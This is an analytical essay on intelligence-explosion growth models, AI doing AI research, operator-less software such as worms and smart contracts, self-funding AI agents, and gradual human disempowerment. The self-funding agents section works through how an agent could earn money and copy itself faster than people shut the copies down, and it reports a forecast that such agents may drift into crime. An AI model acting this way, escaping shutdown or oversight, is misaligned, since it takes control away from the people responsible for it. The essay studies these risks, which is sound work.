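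Benthall argued that resistance would rise, using prediction as his example. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware. It cannot improve its starting assumptions by thought alone, and it has to interact with the outside world to get better data. He therefore expected many competing systems instead of one dominant one, and thought the regulators of computing hardware and data storage might have more influence on AI's future than the researchers who design its algorithms. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, likewise write that the picture of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

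Benthall's limits are real, but they matter only if AI systems are near them. Perfect calculation is a limit for both a pocket calculator and a superintelligence, and it does not show how much more capable the superintelligence could be.

### When growth speeds up

Economists have an equation for how existing knowledge and research effort combine to produce new knowledge:

dA/dt = c × A^φ × L^λ.

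Here A is the level of knowledge or technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is higher if old discoveries provide useful tools, and lower if they have used up the easy ideas. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.75, for example, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^0.75, or about 1.7.

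Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, g = c × A^(φ − 1) × L^λ. With a fixed number of researchers, φ alone decides what happens to it:

| φ | Growth rate as A rises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls | Each doubling of A takes longer than the last |
| Equal to 1 | Stays the same | A doubles at regular intervals |
| Above 1 | Rises | Each doubling of A comes sooner than the last |

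Chollet's straight line is the case where φ is 0, since A then rises by the same amount every year.

Growth can be steady even when φ is below 1, as long as research effort keeps growing. Suppose effort grows at a rate n. The growth rate of A stays constant when the drag from harder ideas, (1 − φ)g, equals the push from extra researchers, λn. Therefore

g = λn/(1 − φ).

This is how Yudkowsky can be right about GDP while Chollet is right that each gain makes the next one harder.

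If AI does the research, better technology may also mean more researchers. Suppose research effort is proportional to A, so L = bA. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^φ × (bA)^λ = c × b^λ × A^(φ + λ).

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1), so it rises with A if φ + λ is above 1. In Benthall's linear case, φ is −1 and λ is 1, so their sum is 0 and growth does not explode.

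Suppose, for example, that φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.75, and that A starts at 1 and grows at 10 per cent a year. One laboratory has a fixed number of human researchers. In the other, AI does the research, and its effort grows in proportion to A.

| Rise in A | Years with human researchers | Years with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 to 4 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| 4 to 8 | 16.6 | 4.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 23.4 | 3.8 |

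Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both laboratories, but growth accelerates in the AI laboratory and slows in the other. In the AI laboratory, the equation has A reaching infinity after 40 years. In practice, something the equation leaves out, such as electricity, would run short first. The result depends heavily on λ. If λ were 0.4, φ + λ would be 0.9 and growth would slow in the AI laboratory too.

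### How much harder ideas are getting

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity fell in nearly every field they examined, and for the American economy as a whole it halved about every 13 years. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

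The equation suggests that the figure for chips is weaker evidence against an explosion than it first appears. Over about 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors. In steady growth this ratio, r, equals g/n, which is λ/(1 − φ). If φ is below 1, then r is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. Falling research productivity shows that φ is below 1, which rules out an explosion with a fixed number of researchers but not one in which the number of researchers grows along with the technology.

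The chip industry did not go through runaway self-improvement, because a chip with twice as many transistors cannot do the work of twice as many chip designers. Spending on factories also grew enormously, so research explains only part of the repeated doubling in transistor counts.

For the economy as a whole, by contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and, in the notation used here, a φ of −1.4. These give an r of about 0.3, far too low for an explosion. Research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, which, with these exponents, sustains technological growth of only about 1.3 per cent a year.

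Progress could become very fast without an explosion if AIs that do research multiply for other reasons, such as companies buying more computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if AI raised effective research effort fivefold a year for a decade, technology would reach about 50 times its starting level, which would take more than 300 years at the usual rate.

For AI that improves AI, the ratio for AI software matters most. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains why existing estimates of it may be wrong. They measure how much less computing power it takes to train a model of a given quality, but leave out reductions in the computing power needed to run it, which let more AI researchers run at once. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on that growth.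 For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones. If computing power stopped growing, software might improve more slowly than the past suggests.

AI researchers have also used up some of their own easy gains, which came from discoveries that can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of deleting duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

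### How much AI research AI does

In the numerical example, AI does all of the AI laboratory's research. In 2026, AI does much of the work but not all. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published internal figures in June of that year, and Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that each Claude model might soon build the next without human involvement.

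According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

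By Amdahl's law, if writing code takes half an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic has already encountered this limit, because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and how to score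 it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at judging which problems matter and which results to trust. It tested this on 129 moments in real projects when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64 per cent of the time, as judged by another Claude model given the project's outcome. The researchers' choices at these moments were mistakes, so they were easier to improve on. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

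Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared AI with people more directly. They gave eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, to 20 models and 24 experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

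This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Diminishing returns within each problem probably explain much of the difference. If an expert's last 20 hours add little, a slightly better model can match the expert's final score in half the time without ending up far ahead.

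None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72 per cent of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing one and 8 per cent modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so the result is not clear evidence that AI lacks originality.

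People kept one clear advantage in judging whether a result meant something. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The problems also came with a reliable score, which real research often lacks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, though that is too few to be confident about the size of the drop.

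Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The estimated chance of an explosion driven by better choice of experiments alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that frontier research, which uses far more chips, will follow the same trend. The trend is also not direct evidence of a self-improving loop, because models got better partly through companies spending more on computers and staff, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from AI's own research.

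### Limits set by experiments and computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accounts for this in the growth equation with σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power in research. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computers, and the condition for an explosion is still φ + λ above 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of computers caps useful research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ alone to be above 1, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have produced one.

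The AI laboratory in the numerical example would therefore speed up if σ were above 1 and slow down if it were below. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 reached the experts' results with less than half as much computing power, which is some evidence that better judgment can get more out of a limited supply. But some experiments are unavoidable, and what works on a small model may fail on a large one.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky roughly guessed that progress would speed up perhaps 50-fold if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had to wait for ordinary computers. He guessed that it would speed up at most fivefold if ordinary researchers had computers a thousand times faster. These guesses allow for large bottlenecks but still imply a huge change.

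People could be the bottleneck instead. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, if some research tasks still need a person, research capacity grows only as fast as AI takes over those tasks, however cheap AI labour becomes. A company with a million AI programmers and ten people who decide what to build might gain little from adding a million more programmers.

Outside AI research, many delays have nothing to do with intelligence. Anthropic points out that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, however intelligent the researchers are. So even if AI came to improve itself very quickly, medicine could change much more slowly than software.

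### The five questions applied to science and technology

Science has no goal of its own. Scientists want answers, recognition or a salary, and the governments and companies that pay them want anything from cures to weapons.

No one directs science as a whole, though funders steer large parts of it. Inventions often do not depend on any one person either. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

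Knowledge is easy to copy, but a human researcher needs about twenty years of education. A company can copy an AI researcher as many times as its computers allow, so the number of researchers could start to grow with the technology.

People have used science and technology to improve science and technology for centuries, but the economy's technology improves by 1.3 per cent a year and so takes about 50 years to double. AI's skill at choosing experiments recently doubled in three months, but research needs many other skills.

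Harder problems, slow experiments and lack of money have all limited research, and scientists have also paused it on purpose. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and most laboratories waited until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. Few laboratories could do such work then, and most relied on public funding. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading AI developers verifiably did the same, but notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

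## Worms and blockchains: software without an operator

Companies, states, laboratories and most markets need people to carry out each step, but some software does not. A computer worm copies itself across a network without anyone opening a file, and a program on a blockchain can hold and pay out money for years after its developers have left. Neither is intelligent, so any difficulty in stopping them comes from how they run.

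### The worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show that network security was poor, and he meant the program to spread widely without drawing attention. The worm broke into certain Unix machines through flaws in their utility programs and copied itself onto them, as Spafford explains in *The Internet Worm Incident*.

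To keep copies from piling up on one machine, Morris designed the worm so that a new copy would usually shut down if it found another already there. But an administrator could have protected a machine by making it appear infected, so Morris made one in seven new copies stay regardless. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. A machine that received 70 copies would keep about ten, and many computers soon had little capacity left for anything else.

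The usual figure is that the worm infected 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet, which the FBI's retrospective *The Morris Worm* repeats as an estimate. The total comes from counts of the time. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), for example, gives 60,000 hosts. The evidence for the one-tenth share is much weaker. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, wrote that he was there when someone guessed it. The astronomer Clifford Stoll, who surveyed the network, found about 2,000 infected machines within fifteen hours. Spafford's "thousands of machines" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

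Morris could not call the worm back. A friend at Harvard posted anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the worm had clogged the network and few people saw them in time. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and distributed fixes within about a day, while administrators disconnected their machines. Restarting a computer removed the worm, though it could return until someone fixed the flaws it exploited. The disruption lasted for days, but administrators could end it without finding the worm's author.

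Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, lasted much longer. It infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had published a fix for the main flaw a month earlier. Security companies and researchers took over the web addresses that the worm was programmed to check for instructions, and its makers stopped updating it in 2009. Six years after its release, researchers at Delft University of Technology still found about a million infected machines. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. By then no one was directing Conficker, but it kept running because the owners of those machines had not noticed it or had not bothered to remove it.

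### How a blockchain and a smart contract work

A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers keep at the same time. On Ethereum, one of the largest, a payment from Ann to Ben goes through four steps:

1. Ann signs the payment with a secret key and sends it to the network with a small fee in ether, Ethereum's currency.
2. The software picks a validator, someone who has put down ether as a deposit, to gather recent payments into a block.
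3. The validator adds a fingerprint of the previous block, which is a number calculated from everything in it.
4. Other computers check that Ann signed the payment and had the money, then add the block to their copies of the ledger.

If someone alters an old payment, that block's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy stored in the next block, so the other computers reject the altered ledger. Validators earn fees and new ether for honest work and can lose their deposits for cheating.

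A smart contract is a program that is stored on the ledger and can hold money. For example, a village that wants a new school roof could use a contract to collect donations, pay the builder if donations reach 100 ether by June, and otherwise let each donor take their money back. No treasurer could steal the money. The program runs only when someone sends it a transaction and pays the fee. Every computer that keeps the full ledger then runs it and records the same result.

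Some contracts have an administrator who can change them. Others are immutable, meaning nobody, including their authors, can edit or delete them. An author can give up control of a contract but can never get it back.

### The DAO

The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund without managers. In spring 2016 people sent ether to a smart contract and received tokens that let them vote on what the fund should back. It raised ether worth about $150 million, roughly a seventh of all the ether then in existence.

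A flaw in the contract made it pay out money before recording the payment, which let a user withdraw the same balance repeatedly. On 17 June someone used this to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into an offshoot of the fund. The fund's rules locked the money there for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about how to respond.

Some thought the code was the agreement and the attacker had only used it as written. Others replied that no investor had agreed to be robbed. Ethereum's developers wrote new software that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, but they could not make anyone install it. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87 per cent was in favour, though the holders who voted had only about 5 per cent of all ether. On 20 July most of the people running the network switched to the new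 software. A minority kept the old ledger, which survives as Ethereum Classic and on which the attacker still has the money.

Ethereum has no off switch, but its users can override a program if enough of them agree, which they rarely do. When hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, Ethereum's users did not reverse the theft. The thieves could move the money at once, so reversing it would have meant undoing many innocent people's transactions. The earlier rescue had been practical because The DAO's rules delayed withdrawals.

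### Tornado Cash and the question of ownership

Anyone can read Ethereum's ledger, so anyone who learns which account is yours can see what you own and whom you pay. Tornado Cash is a set of contracts that hide the connection between the account that deposits money and the account that later receives it. If five people each pay 100 ether into a pool and later withdraw it to new accounts, an onlooker cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. With thousands of users, tracing the money becomes very hard.

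*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett 2024), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the developers gave up control. They put the software on Ethereum in 2019 and could at first change the pools. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that made at least twenty contracts immutable. One man used the pools to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. North Korean hackers used them to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury added the contracts to its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with them.

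Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can keep others out. He concluded that the pools were not property, because nobody can keep anyone out of them. Even under the sanctions, the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money.

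The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025, and a month later a Texas court barred the department from enforcing the sanctions again. Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison in May 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. None of this altered the pools, which remain on Ethereum in late 2026 and still accept deposits.

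The ruling is narrow because it interprets one word in a 1977 law, which Willett suggested Congress might update. It also does not show that the contracts are beyond anyone's influence. The opinion says that contract accounts "do not require validators", which is misleading, because each deposit or withdrawal takes effect only once a validator puts it into a block.

Many validators responded to the sanctions. By November 2022, nearly four-fifths of new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out sanctioned transactions, according to the tracking site MEV Watch. But Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If one block in five is open to these transactions, the average wait is five blocks, or one minute. If one in a hundred is, the wait is still only 20 minutes. To shut the pools completely, a majority of validators would also have to reject other validators' blocks that contained such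 transactions, which would take a collective decision like the one Ethereum's users made in 2016.

### Machines, power and a reason to run them

A blockchain seems to run itself because the people who run it are scattered and mostly strangers to each other. They still have to supply computers and electricity, and they do so because it pays. In 2021 the Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining, the work of adding blocks to the currency's ledger, and about half of the network's computing power vanished within two months. Blocks arrived more slowly for a while, but the ban did not stop Bitcoin, because mining was still profitable in other countries. By the end of the year, miners there had made up the loss.

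Blockchains with less money behind them are much easier to attack. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gathered enough computing power to rewrite recent parts of Ethereum Classic's ledger and spend the same coins twice. They succeeded because too few people were spending money to protect the ledger, not because its code had become worse.

*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an even clearer case. The contract's creators wanted to build artificial agents that would live for themselves, "not as a tool for humans". In 2022 they ran a self-copying contract on Rinkeby, a network for testing Ethereum software. Ethereum's developers retired Rinkeby in 2023, and the contract could not give anyone a reason to keep the network's machines on.

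### Programs that pay for their own hosting

A program that could earn money would supply that reason itself. Its creator could lose interest or die, and hosting companies would keep it running as long as it paid its bills. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence for AI agents:

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
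| 1 | Use tools on someone else's account | Closing the account |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its machine |
| 3 | Rent machines and start new copies of itself | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Change its own methods when conditions change | The same, while it adapts to each attempt |

An agent reaches the second level when its expected income covers what it spends on AI models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Reaching the third level also depends on how long each copy survives. As with a rumour, the number of copies grows only if each one leaves more than one successor on average. Suppose an agent earns $10 a day, spends $7 and needs $60 to set up a copy. It can afford one every 20 days. If people shut down each copy after 15 days on average, each leaves 0.75 successors and the line dies out. If they take 30 days, each leaves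 1.5 and the line grows.

Some of the technology needed to run software without an operator already exists. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists payment standards that let websites charge software directly. Networks of privately owned computers sell processing time to any buyer, including a program, without requiring an account. An agent can keep its cryptographic keys in a sealed part of a chip, where even the machine's owner cannot read them. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) concludes that some agents already run "with no human able to reach in and stop them".

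That goes too far, because someone who cannot read a program's keys can still unplug the machine it runs on. Similarly, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that an agent with its own wallet can pay without asking for approval, but an administrator can still shut down its server. An agent becomes hard to stop only when it has copies with many hosts and enough income to replace the copies it loses.

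The largest public attempt so far is iLands, a platform on which people create AI agents that look for paid work online. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the finances in September 2026 in a statement that Smith (2026) reproduced. A thousand of the platform's tokens represent about $1 of computing, and an agent spends about 230 a day, or 23 cents. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, enough for 13 to 43 days at that rate. The platform had more than 27,000 agents, so together they would have needed to earn over $6,000 a day to support themselves. Tang said the company was covering much of the cost.

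Sales have been rare. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes one that would have kept an average agent running for about 35 days, so an agent needs only one such customer a month. Yet an agent that wrote to Tangermann (*AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, 2026) had received no orders in 26 days. In December, *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* (Koebler, 2026) quoted another that had covered the news for 78 days and earned nothing. Agents with plenty of customers have less reason to email journalists, so these cases probably make the platform look worse than it is. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reports a few successes, including a $100 music licence, among 77,508 active agents in October.

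The agents also depend on the company. While Koebler was preparing the December article, Tang brought back agents that had run out of money, although the agents belonged to users. Most iLands agents are still at the first level of Qu and colleagues' scale.

Other projects had similar trouble separating income from support:

- Automaton, which its creator Sigil released in early 2026, follows the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." But Sigil bought the servers for the service that hosts it. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports the creator's claim that thousands of these agents were running and that some used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes, which is evidence of spending rather than profit.
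- On Spore.fun, which opened in 2024, each agent issues a cryptocurrency token. Once all its tokens together are worth $500,000 on paper, it can produce two "children", whose traits the token holders vote on, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). With a billion tokens, a single sale at a twentieth of a cent is enough to imply that value. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites a study of the project that recorded both survivals and extinctions.
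- Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, became a millionaire on paper, largely because people sent it tokens they hoped it would promote.

Qu and colleagues accept that no agent is fully self-sovereign yet, but they argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, and that costs are falling. They cite a test from late 2025 in which the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a lot since then, so lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle.

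Competition may be a more lasting obstacle for independent agents. As Tangermann points out, a publisher who wanted AI-written articles could get them from ChatGPT for free. An independent agent has to compete with the same models working directly for the customer, so it would make little profit from honest work. Fraud does not face that competition, because its victims are not customers choosing between services. Qu and colleagues expect that agents seeking steady income might drift towards crime if it pays better, even if nobody intended it. If so, the first agents to support themselves for long could be among those most involved in crime.

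### The five questions applied to self-running software

The Morris worm and the Tornado Cash pools follow instructions and have no goals, but an AI agent that looks for work in order to stay online meets List's conditions for agency, even though someone gave it that goal.

Worms and smart contracts need less direction than any company or state. Nobody has to approve what they do, and the people who wrote them may be unable to stop them. But they run only as long as other people keep the machines they run on switched on.

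Worms are fully self-replicating. Smart contracts can create other contracts when someone prompts them. An agent with money could rent server space for its own copies, but none has been shown to sustain successive generations of copies on its earnings alone.

None of the older programs improves itself. Conficker's makers wrote its updates, and an immutable contract cannot correct its own mistakes. Some AI agents revise their own code and methods, but they can also make themselves worse, and Qu and colleagues list reliable self-modification as an unsolved problem.

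People stopped the Morris worm by repairing and restarting their machines, but Conficker survived on machines that were neglected. Sanctions and prosecutions affected people around Tornado Cash but did not close its pools. The self-funding agents of 2026 have so far been limited by a simpler problem, since hardly anyone wants to buy what they sell.

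## Companies and states with AI in place of people

Unlike the self-funding agents of 2026, AI inside an existing company or ministry does not have to find its own buyers, because the organisation already has customers or taxpayers. The need for people has helped keep companies and states in check, and that need shrinks as AI takes over more of the work.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

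Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in all three. No AI system has to seize power or even disobey anyone. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems on purpose, by voting, buying and striking. They also influence them just by being needed, because the systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
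3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

People easily overlook the influence they have from being needed, because no economy or state has ever done without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Cafés serve coffee that their customers like because those customers have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody pays them to work.

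Suppose AI cuts labour's share of GDP from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. If GDP triples meanwhile, total pay halves, from 60 to 30 per cent of the old GDP. If GDP grows tenfold, total pay rises to 100 per cent of the old GDP, so workers are better off, but their spending is now a small part of what businesses earn. Kulveit and colleagues call this second outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live well but most of the economy no longer responds to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

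People who own shares could live on the profits instead of wages. But ownership may not protect them for long when an economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and those people can refuse to cooperate. AI could take over surveillance and some of the fighting, and might detect a protest before it grew. Culture also depends less on people once AI systems can carry ideas. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out much the same persona in other companies' models.

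Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems cannot be relied on to correct one another, because fixing a problem in one often moves it to another. If AI takes people's jobs, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens then depend on the government for their living and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If manipulative AI material spreads through the culture, the government can regulate it, but this gives the government more control over what citizens read. Companies that profit from AI can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising to promote its use, as tobacco companies did for cigarettes.

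As in other competitive traps, an organisation that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that the competition will probably start earlier, between people working alone and people working with AI assistants. If the assistants shift what these teams produce away from what people value, human influence could shrink even while people still hold every job.

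Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit holds companies and countries back, the more they gain by getting around it. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

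The third step is the most open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies often treat them better than workers, partly because so many of them vote. So votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in states that still need most adults, and the officials who carry out election results expect to grow old themselves. Votes might give people less protection in a state that needed hardly anyone.

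### States that live on oil

Some governments already rely on rents such as oil revenue and collect little tax from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these governments should respond less to their citizens than others do.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They followed each country over time, in some cases since 1800, and found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as their oil income grew. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when oil was discovered there in 1938, so comparing it with Denmark cannot show how oil affected its government.

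Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy, but only after many governments took over their oilfields in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. This fits the mechanism, because oil money can make a government less dependent on taxpayers only if the government receives it. But Andersen and Ross had seen the earlier results before they divided the period, so their finding is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

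Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969, and it stayed one. It kept high taxes on wages and saved much of the oil money in a fund. Norway shows that good institutions can survive oil wealth, but its government still had other reasons to need people, so its example doesn't show that institutions would survive if those reasons disappeared.

Oil states also show that people can lose political power without becoming poor. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens, partly to keep them loyal. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new spending. This looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment.

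Irwin and colleagues expect AI to put other governments in a similar position by shrinking the wages they tax. They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of GDP:

maximum labour tax = s ÷ (1 + εs),

where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how much taxable work responds to taxes. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is about 46 per cent of GDP when labour's share is 60 per cent, and under 10 per cent when labour's share is 10 per cent.

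One proposal is to replace the tax revenue lost when AI replaces workers with a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Only final consumers would pay it, so the government would still need people who could afford AI services. But if those people got their income from the government, the tax would only return the government's own money, and they would have little leverage over the government.

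Even oil states have needed some people's cooperation. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production from about six million barrels a day to under two million, which helped bring down the shah. Bahrain's government survived mass protests in 2011 with the help of Saudi troops, and it had long recruited many of its police and soldiers from other countries because foreigners had fewer ties to the protesters. Automated oilfields and security forces would remove the risk that workers strike or soldiers side with protesters, so AI could make rulers even less dependent on people than oil has.

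### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out strikes and revolts of this kind. He thinks they include feedback that makes things worse but none that counteracts it, so in these scenarios society slides towards disaster with little opposition.

He gives several reasons to expect a rougher course. People act on their beliefs about AI even when those beliefs are false, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make the bank fail. People who lose their jobs may organise against those whose living depends on AI. Many of the people losing jobs would be skilled professionals, who are better placed to organise than nineteenth-century weavers were. AI would also spread at different speeds in different countries because their laws and institutions differ. Some people will become attached to AI companions,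 while others will resent machines that limit their choices.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a possible sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. The break could come before the technology and might prevent it from being developed.

In his historical examples, resistance to machines had mixed results. When English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

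Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They describe strikes, boycotts and revolution as restraints that AI would weaken, and they argue that anyone who tried to stop the process in one system would meet pressure from the others. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Iran's oil workers were powerful because the government could not easily replace them. Jedlička is probably right to expect conflict, but resistance has the best chance before AI can do the work of both the strikers and the police. He accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest erupted, and by then it might be too late.

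### A company with no human members

Company law usually requires a human in some role. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a corporation's directors must be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that the limited liability company (LLC) offers a way around such rules, because its members can arrange its affairs largely as they like. A founder would set up an LLC as its only member, sign an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and then leave the company. The program would not be a legal person, but it would control one that could own property, sign contracts and sue.

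Several American states follow a model law that dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the founder's agreement could override this rule. Alternatively, two LLCs could each become the other's only member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept a company with nobody in it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. He thought such companies would be useful to criminals, and that states would be slow to ban them because states compete for company registrations.

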